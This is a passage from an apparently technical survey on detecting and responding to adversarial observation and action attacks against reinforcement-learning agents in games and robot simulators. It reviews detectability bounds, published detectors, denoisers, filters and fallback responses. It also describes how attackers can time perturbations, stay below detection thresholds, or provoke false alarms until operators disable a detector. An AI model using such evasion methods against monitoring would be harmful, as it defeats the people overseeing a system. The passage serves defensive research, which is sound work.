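With so few people, the study could easily miss a moderate difference. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/54 or 1/108, which fits nine participants rather than ten. If the judgements were independent, the results would be compatible with people flagging the constrained attack ten percentage points more often than clean play. The CartPole clips were only ten frames long, and the viewers had little experience of the system. A trained operator watching for several minutes might do better, but could detect the perfectly hidden attack only if they could also see something besides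 the agent's observations.

### Attacks on the agent's actions

The same statistical limit applies when an attacker changes the agent's actions instead of its observations. *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel of Markov Decision Processes* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021) studies an attacker positioned between the agent and its environment. The agent sees the true state and knows which action it chose, but not which action the environment received. It can detect the attack only when the next state differs from what its chosen action should have produced.

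They argue that an attack with a small perturbation budget can still be easy to detect, because the visibility of a change depends on the environment. Suppose a robot's next position is its current position plus its action plus random noise with standard deviation σ, and the attacker shifts every action by 0.1. The divergence per step is then 0.1²/(2σ²). If σ is 0.01, the divergence is 50, and a single step is enough to detect the attack. If σ is 1, it is 0.005, and the same shift is hard to detect.

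Russo and Proutiere call the average divergence per step the information rate, I. They use it to calculate how long detection takes. The best detector adds up how much more likely each transition is under attack than in clean play, measured by the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Once the attack starts, this sum grows by I per step on average. To allow only one false alarm every T steps, the alarm threshold has to be about ln T. The average delay is therefore at least about

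ln(T)/I,

when T is large, and a CUSUM rule that knows the attack comes close to this minimum. For one false alarm in 10,000 steps, ln T is 9.2. At an information rate of 0.005, detection takes about 1,840 steps, by which time a 1,000-step episode has ended.

This formula averages the divergence over play under attack, while Franzmeyer and colleagues average it over clean play. The two values are almost equal for slight changes but can differ a lot for large ones, so figures from the two papers aren't interchangeable.

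The environment also needs some noise of its own. If an altered action can lead to a state that the chosen action could not have produced, the information rate is infinite, and a detector with a perfect model can detect the attack from one such transition. The same obstacle rules out perfectly hidden observation attacks in deterministic environments.

Russo and Proutiere compared two attacks in a simulated warehouse-management task with uncertain demand. One could change each order by at most three units, and the other was limited to an information rate of 0.21. They chose these limits so that both attacks did similar damage. The attack with the limited information rate took roughly three times as long to detect, even for a CUSUM detector given an exact model of the attack. This attack made random changes, which are generally harder to detect than deterministic ones.

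They also studied a system with linear dynamics, such as a simple motor under feedback control. As the attacker gives more weight to damage, the system moves closer to instability and the information rate rises, which makes the attack easier to detect. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen suspected a similar trade-off for SO-INRD but could show it only by experiment. The severity of the trade-off depends on the task. In the two-state example, an attacker can remove five sixths of the return without leaving any trace.

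For an environment with a limited number of states and known transition probabilities, Russo and Proutiere's method can minimize an upper bound on the information rate over all attacks that reduce the average reward to a given level. A designer could use the results to compare policies and choose the one whose attackers would be easiest to detect. The calculation covers only attacks on actions, and they leave attacks on observations to later work.

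### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

The computational limit applies even when attacked and clean inputs differ enough to tell apart in principle. Tramèr (2022) proved it for image classifiers in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. His detector is a classifier that may reject an input instead of labeling it. It is robust on an image up to distance e if it labels the original image correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within distance e.

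Given such a detector, the following procedure classifies altered images within distance e/2 of the original without rejecting any:

1. Run the detector on the altered image. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within distance e/2 of the altered image for an input that the detector accepts, and use the label it gives to that input.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

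The proof checks that the label is always correct. Let x be the original image and x̂ the altered one, at most e/2 away.

- If the detector accepts x̂, its label is correct, because x̂ is within e of x and the detector is robust there.
- If it rejects x̂, the search always finds something, because x itself lies within e/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The procedure never has to guess.
- The search may find some other input x′ instead of x. But x′ is at most e/2 from x̂, which is at most e/2 from x, so x′ is at most e from x. Since the detector accepts x′, the label it gives is correct.

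The argument resembles one about error-correcting codes. If the only valid messages are 000 and 111, a receiver can detect one or two wrong digits, because the result isn't a valid message, but it can correct only one, by choosing the nearer valid message.

The search makes this classifier impractical. Even if each input in a Pong observation could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power 28,224 candidates, and no known method reliably finds an accepted one for an arbitrary neural network. The result therefore doesn't rule out robust detection, but a claim to have achieved it implies that a classifier built from the same training data can resist attacks of half the size.

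The implication also works in the other direction. Given a classifier that is robust up to e/2, a detector can reject any input that has a differently labelled neighbour within e/2. This detector is robust up to e, but it also rejects clean images that lie too close to a boundary. (The theorem covers any measure of distance, but its proof needs a point halfway between the original and the altered image. The norms in this field provide one, while some other measures of distance do not.)

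Results for defences with mathematically proven guarantees roughly match the factor of two. The best such classifier Tramèr cites for small colour pictures was correct on 39% of images for changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, and a detector with a proven guarantee reached 37% for changes of up to 8/255. When the limits were doubled, the figures were 33% for classification at 8/255 and 32% for detection at 16/255.

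### What published detectors would imply

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published image detectors. He made a cautious estimate of the accuracy each one claimed under attack, from the sum of its false positive rate, its miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate. He compared this estimate with the accuracy of the best known robust classifier at half the distance. For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claim implied a more robust classifier than any then known, although none of the papers mentioned this.

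The table shows six of these comparisons, for detectors by Miller, Raghuram, Lee, Roth, Yu and Jha, each with colleagues. The first four comparisons used CIFAR-10 and the last two used ImageNet.

| Detector | Distance e | Implied accuracy at e/2 | Best known classifier at e/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 2.9, Euclidean | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | 4.0, Euclidean | at least 56% | 10% |
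| Lee and colleagues | 20/255, maximum | at least 81% | 59% |
| Roth and colleagues | 8/255, maximum | at least 66% | 79% |
| Yu and colleagues | 26/255, maximum | at least 7% | 5% |
| Jha and colleagues | 2/255, maximum | at least 30% | 55% |

Raghuram and colleagues made an even less plausible claim about handwritten digits. They reported detecting at least 95% of attacks within a Euclidean distance of 8.9, with at most 20% false positives. That distance is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed to change an image that much can often replace a 3 with a genuine 8, which no detector could flag without also flagging clean images.

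This check can reveal suspiciously strong claims, but a detector that passes it can still be weak. The odds test of Roth and colleagues is one of the two detectors whose claimed performance seemed plausible, yet attacks designed for it reduced its detection rate to zero. Yu and colleagues claimed a result only two percentage points above the best classifier's, and their detector also failed.

Even a large gap may not prove a mistake, depending on what makes robust classification difficult. The classifier in the proof has unlimited computing power when it runs, so a supporter of the detector could argue that current classifiers do worse because they lack computing power. Tramèr thinks they more likely lack training data. As evidence, though not proof, he points out that classifiers given standard robust training on CIFAR-10 already resist attacks on all their training images and fail only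 on new ones, and that theory for simpler problems also suggests more data is necessary.

### A high detection rate is not a worst-case claim

The theorem's condition covers every possible change within the distance e, so a detector that catches 99% of the attacks in a test doesn't satisfy it. The search in the proof may find an input that no attack in the test produced, and if the detector accepts that input with the wrong label, the constructed classifier is wrong too.

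Most of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks. Tramèr treated their results as estimates of worst-case performance because the papers presented their detectors as generally robust. If the results are taken only as detection rates for particular attacks, they may well be accurate, and no conclusion about robust classification follows from them. SO-INRD's high rates should also be read as rates for particular attacks, since its designers found attacks that often escape it.

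### From image labels to actions

Tramèr's theorem is about images, but its proof doesn't depend on the inputs being images. An agent that always takes the most probable action from a finite set is a classifier whose labels are actions. The correct label for a clean observation is defined here as the action the policy would choose for it. Suppose a detector accepts clean observations and flags every observation within distance e of a clean one that would change the action. It can then be used to construct a policy that keeps the same action when a clean observation is changed by up to e/2. In Pong, actions with the same effect can share a label.

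The proof also implies that a detector that examines one observation at a time can't succeed if two ordinary situations call for different actions and their observations are less than e apart. An attacker can then show one observation in place of the other, and the detector must either flag an observation that also occurs in clean play or let the agent take the wrong action. In Pong this isn't a problem when e is small, because moving the ball changes some pixels almost from black to white. A robot's readings vary smoothly, so two normal states less than e apart may well require different actions. A detector that also uses earlier observations can sometimes determine which of the two states is possible.

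The theorem also covers such a detector if the whole recent history counts as its input and it raises the alarm before the agent takes the wrong action. AD³, which waits for hundreds of actions in Pong, and CUSUM rules with a long delay raise the alarm too late for the theorem to cover them, but the statistical limit still applies to both.

Tramèr's argument about training data is weaker for agents. Labelled photographs are limited in number, whereas a simulator can generate as much clean play as computing time allows. If a shortage of data is the main obstacle to robust image classifiers, that obstacle may be smaller for agents trained in simulators. A claim of worst-case detection for such an agent can still be compared with the best robust policy at half the perturbation budget, but a large gap would be weaker evidence that the claim is wrong than it is for image classifiers.

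## What the agent does after an alarm

An agent can't decline to act on a suspicious observation the way an image classifier can decline to label a suspicious picture, because its environment keeps changing and standing still is also an action. The Pong agents that Tekgul and Marchal attacked in 2021 had to choose an action every 0.067 seconds. After an alarm, an agent can act on a predicted observation, repair the one it received, switch to a more cautious policy, stop, or hand control to a person.

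Each of these responses works only if the alarm comes in time. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) presents a detector designed to meet this need for backdoored agents, which someone has trained to fail when a certain trigger appears. The detector scores each step without seeing later ones, whereas the most general earlier method needed a complete episode to identify the bad steps. Its average area under the ROC curve over seven games was about 0.86.

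### Acting on a predicted frame

Visual foresight always has a replacement action available, because it already runs the policy on the predicted frame to compute its detection score. In 2017, Lin and colleagues raised the share of attacked steps from zero to 100% in five Atari games. They report that acting on the predicted frame preserved the agent's performance even when a large share of steps was attacked, though they published the returns only as curves. Choosing a random action after each alarm did much worse, so the benefit came from the prediction as well as the alarm.

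Tekgul and Marchal report results for their own version of visual foresight under attacks that lasted the whole game. In Freeway with no attack, the agent's return was 34 without the defence and 32 with it. The table shows returns under attack, first without the defence and then with it. The last four attacks add fixed patterns. UAP-S and UAP-O use small patterns chosen to change the action in most frames, while OSFW and OSFW(U) compute theirs by averaging the policy's gradient over many frames.

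| Attack | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.02 | Budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0 → 32.6 | 0.0 → 32.6 | 0.0 → 32.6 |
| UAP-S | 2.1 → 22.9 | 0.1 → 24.0 | 2.2 → 29.0 |
| UAP-O | 4.0 → 25.8 | 0.8 → 25.6 | 2.2 → 23.9 |
| OSFW | 2.0 → 24.1 | 1.0 → 1.1 | 1.2 → 1.0 |
| OSFW(U) | 0.5 → 20.9 | 0.0 → 4.4 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

Visual foresight restored the full return under FGSM at every budget, but against OSFW it stopped helping when the budget doubled. A larger budget sometimes helped the defender. In Pong, the defended return under UAP-S rose from 0.7 at a budget of 0.01 to 9.4 at 0.02, perhaps because larger changes set off more alarms.

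A robustly trained Freeway agent scored 30 without an attack, at least 29.4 under every attack at a budget of 0.02, and about 21 at 0.05. It was therefore a better choice than visual foresight against fixed patterns at the two smaller budgets, but visual foresight was better against FGSM.

### Repairing a robot's readings

Xiong and colleagues pass each flagged observation to a second network, the denoiser, which estimates the true readings from the altered ones and the earlier sequence. They trained it on the two attacks described earlier, the opposite attack, which changes the action, and the Q-function attack, which lowers the estimated future reward. They also tested it on two attacks it had not seen. One was a learned adversary. The other was the enchanting attack, in which a planner picks harmful actions and the attacker alters the observations so that the agent takes them.

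The table gives their 2022 results for policies trained with TD3 and PPO. Each cell shows the return without the defence, then with it. The unattacked returns are calculated from the percentages in the paper and rounded to the nearest hundred.

| Robot and policy | No attack | Opposite (trained on) | Q-function (trained on) | Learned adversary (unseen) | Enchanting (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
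| Hopper, TD3 | 3600 | 390 → 2219 | 960 → 3328 | 267 → 2814 | 1629 → 3287 |
| Hopper, PPO | 3200 | 271 → 2615 | 700 → 3569 | 247 → 3068 | 217 → 2751 |
| Walker2d, TD3 | 4700 | 751 → 4005 | 478 → 4329 | 187 → 4772 | 762 → 4538 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 4000 | 241 → 1785 | 3510 → 4737 | −38 → 1393 | 1582 → 1741 |
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 9800 | 1770 → 8946 | 1603 → 8471 | 1017 → 8174 | 1802 → 8838 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 8000 | 1072 → 6115 | 1665 → 4218 | 833 → 3765 | 274 → 4477 |
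| Ant, TD3 | 5800 | 603 → 3516 | −46 → 2137 | −893 → 2809 | 522 → 4729 |
| Ant, PPO | 5700 | −351 → 5404 | −157 → 1042 | 558 → 4574 | 196 → 5497 |
| Humanoid, TD3 | 5500 | 431 → 4849 | 454 → 4042 | 585 → 5130 | 420 → 5125 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 4600 | 531 → 3161 | 406 → 3508 | 415 → 3630 | 396 → 1695 |

The defended agents kept about 75% of their unattacked return, averaged over the ten policies, compared with about 13% without the defence. The result was the same for the attacks used in training and for the unseen ones, which is good evidence that the denoiser learned more than the patterns of two attacks. All four attacks used the same budget for a given robot, so the test doesn't show how well the denoiser works on larger changes.

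The defence did much worse in some cases than the averages suggest. The Ant PPO policy kept only 18% of its return under the Q-function attack, even though the denoiser had been trained on that attack. The defence barely helped the Walker2d PPO policy against the enchanting attack. The detector missed very few altered observations, so missed detections can't explain most of these failures.

The size of the repair error doesn't fully explain it either. Under the opposite attack, the repaired Ant readings were off by about 0.02 on average for both policies, yet the PPO policy kept 95% of its return and the TD3 policy 61%. The remaining error may have been in a more harmful direction for the TD3 policy, or that policy may be more sensitive to errors.

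Xiong and colleagues also compared their defence with robust training against a learned adversary. Under attack, their defence had a higher average return for six of the ten policies and a higher worst return for five. Without an attack, their agents did better in nine of ten cases.

An attacker who knows about the denoiser can target it and the policy together while keeping the detection score low. The most damaging of these attacks reduced the defended return by a further 28%. But in 23 of 40 tests, the agent earned more than it had under the ordinary attack, by up to 63%. The attacker could always have used the ordinary attack instead, so the search for stronger attacks was far from the best possible, and 28% is a weak guide to the worst case.

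### How prediction errors build up

A prediction is most reliable when it starts from a trusted observation. If an attack lasts for many steps, the agent may have to predict each state from its previous prediction, and the errors grow.

Suppose the model's error in a single step is at most ε, and a difference between two starting states grows by a factor of at most L per step. The first predicted state is off by at most ε. The second prediction starts from that false state, so the old error grows to Lε and the model adds a new error of ε. After H steps the total error is at most

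ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1),

when L is not 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same rate of growth. With ε = 0.01, the limits are:

| Steps predicted in a row | L = 0.9 | L = 1.0 | L = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.050 | 0.074 |
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.100 | 0.260 |
| 20 | 0.088 | 0.200 | 1.867 |

If L is below 1, old errors shrink at each step and the total error never exceeds ε/(1 − L), which is 0.1 for L = 0.9. With L = 1.2, the error after five steps can be as large as 0.075, the maximum perturbation allowed to an attacker on Hopper. A prediction error of that size usually does less harm than an attack because no attacker chose its direction, but after 20 steps the prediction may be worthless.

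*Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) presents a model that takes a starting state and a whole sequence of actions and predicts the outcome directly, without feeding its own predictions back in. After five alarms in a row, an agent with such a model could predict the current state from the last trusted observation and the five actions it has taken since.

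Lin and colleagues avoid the build-up differently, by feeding the predictor the frames the agent actually received, even if an attacker had altered them. This keeps the predictions close to what is happening in the game but gives the attacker some influence over them.

Yang and Xu (2024) combine the two kinds of information in *DMBP*. Their diffusion model repairs every observation, with or without an alarm, using the altered reading, the last action and its own earlier repairs. A model trained only on true earlier states handles its own errors poorly in use, so they train it on sequences in which it must rely on its own estimates. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) found two practical weaknesses. A simple application of the method relies on true initial states and performs poorly, and someone has to set the number of repair steps by hand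 for each type and size of disturbance, which brings back some dependence on the attack.

### When one missed frame is enough

A high detection rate gives little protection if a single wrong action can end the episode. Suppose an attacker alters 100 frames and the detector catches each with 99% probability. If misses are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one altered frame gets through. On the narrow bridge from the earlier example, one missed frame may send the agent over the edge, even if the other 99 are repaired correctly.

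An adversarial frame that the detector misses can also spoil later repairs. The policy for an Atari game usually reads the last four frames, so the missed frame stays in its input for three more decisions. A denoiser with memory may carry the error further, because it treats the frame as part of the normal sequence.

Attackers can exploit this by timing their attacks. Xiong and colleagues altered observations only when the agent's estimate of its future reward was low, for instance when a robot was about to fall. Most of their defended robots still kept most of their return, so they could usually tolerate a missed observation in those tasks.

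Detectors that analyze a long stretch of play are especially vulnerable. Tekgul and Marchal designed AD³ for attacks that run throughout an episode, and left for future work attacks that use a few frames to lure the agent into a particular state.

### Cautious policies and spare sensors

After an alarm, the agent can switch to a cautious policy, which gives up some reward to avoid the worst outcomes, for example by driving more slowly. This helps only if the cautious policy's own inputs are trustworthy, so switching isn't enough if it reads the same sensor as the original policy. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) found that altered observations could make controllers violate the safety limits they were trained to respect, even though the attacker had no access to the controllers' weights.

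*Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) combines a cautious policy with a diffusion model that cleans the observations. In Freeway, the agent resisted attacks only with enough cleaning steps, but each extra step slowed it down.

A second sensor may be a better fallback. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, use an agent's learned model of its environment to find and ignore the sensors whose readings least match its predictions. Losing a sensor would itself be unexpected, so they train the model with random sensors missing. In simulated driving, their agent kept earning high rewards as up to five sensors failed. With a single sensor, the agent can reject a badly corrupted reading and act on the model's prediction instead.

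The tests covered noise, glare and other faults, but no deliberate attacks, and at least one sensor always stayed intact. An attacker might keep a compromised sensor in use by making its readings match the model's predictions, or compromise all the sensors at once.

Some designers avoid the choice by filtering every observation. *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, 2025) averages the outputs of three filters in a driving simulator. One adds random noise, one reconstructs the observation with an autoencoder, and one keeps only the observation's main components. Each row below covers 100 episodes, and the agent is under FGSM attack in every row except the first.

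| Condition | Highway: reward | Highway: collision rate | Merging: reward | Merging: collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no filter | 30.63 | 0.03 | 11.93 | 0.01 |
| No filter | 5.87 | 0.50 | 2.90 | 0.69 |
| Random noise | 6.57 | 0.25 | 7.85 | 0.39 |
| Autoencoder | 6.94 | 0.24 | 7.83 | 0.39 |
| Main components | 7.15 | 0.26 | 8.07 | 0.39 |
| All three averaged | 18.38 | 0.09 | 11.49 | 0.02 |

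Averaging can outperform each individual filter if the filters' errors partly cancel. But FGSM was the only attack tested, and it wasn't adapted to the filters. Mohan and colleagues also don't report a run with the filters on and no attack, so it is unknown how much filtering clean observations reduces the agent's performance. A detector limits any such loss by leaving most clean observations unfiltered.

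### Stopping or calling a person

Stopping works well in a game. Tekgul and Marchal suspended Pong whenever AD³ raised an alarm, and the agent lost no games under five attacks at budgets of 0.01 and 0.02. When the agent used visual foresight instead, it lost every game under OSFW and OSFW(U). The comparison is biased towards AD³ because they count a suspended game as not lost, even though the agent hasn't won it. Stopping is much harder for a walking robot in mid-stride or a car on a motorway.

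A person taking over needs time and an independent view of the scene. If the person needs five seconds to understand the situation, an agent that acts every 0.067 seconds makes about 75 decisions in that time, so it needs another response to use until the person takes over. A person who sees only the altered camera image may make the same mistake as the agent. No published test appears to measure how well people take over after alarms from these detectors.

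### What false alarms cost

Each response makes the agent perform worse when there is no attack. Visual foresight lowered the Freeway agent's score from 34 to 32. The denoiser reduced the return of the two HalfCheetah policies by 9% and 5%, and of the other policies by at most 3%. Its false alarms came on no more than one observation in twenty, but stopping the agent that often would make it useless.

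The best false positive rate therefore depends on the response. In the following invented example, an attacker alters one frame in 1,000, and a missed attack costs 50 points. Clean scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and an attack raises the average by 4. Let p be the share of attacked frames, F the cost of a false alarm, and S the saving from catching an attack. Raising an alarm is worthwhile when the observed score is more likely under attack than in clean play by a factor greater than

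(1 − p)F / (pS).

If the agent acts on a prediction, it loses 0.1 points after a false alarm and 10 after a real attack, because the prediction is imperfect. With a cautious policy, it loses 5 points after a false alarm and 15 after a real attack. If it stops, it loses 40 points in either case and then restarts.

| Response | Best false positive rate | True positive rate there | Cost per 1,000 frames | Cost at a false positive rate of 1% |
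|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the prediction | 1.3% | 96% | 13 | 13 |
| Cautious policy | 0.06% | 78% | 26 | 67 |
| Stop | 0.002% | 47% | 46 | 440 |

Without a detector, the agent would lose 50 points per 1,000 frames. If it stopped after each alarm, it would lose almost nine times as many at a false positive rate of 1%, the standard in the 2023 Atari comparison. With the best threshold, stopping saves only four points, and the detector misses more than half of the attacks. A designer could instead use two thresholds, so that the agent acts on the prediction after a weak alarm and stops only after a very strong one.

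The calculation assumes that the attacker wants to mislead the policy. An attacker who only wants to stop the agent can provoke alarms on purpose. This is easier than misleading the policy because any sufficiently abnormal observation will do, whatever its effect on the action. In the example, if the agent stops at each of ten provoked alarms, it loses 400 points, and each stop does 80% as much damage as a missed attack. If it acts on accurate predictions instead, it loses about one point in total.

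The clean false positive rate gives no protection against deliberately provoked alarms, since it measures only how often alarms occur by accident. Raising the threshold doesn't help much if the attacker can make a larger change, and it would let more harmful attacks through. An attacker could therefore benefit from provoking alarms until the operator raises the threshold or switches the detector off.
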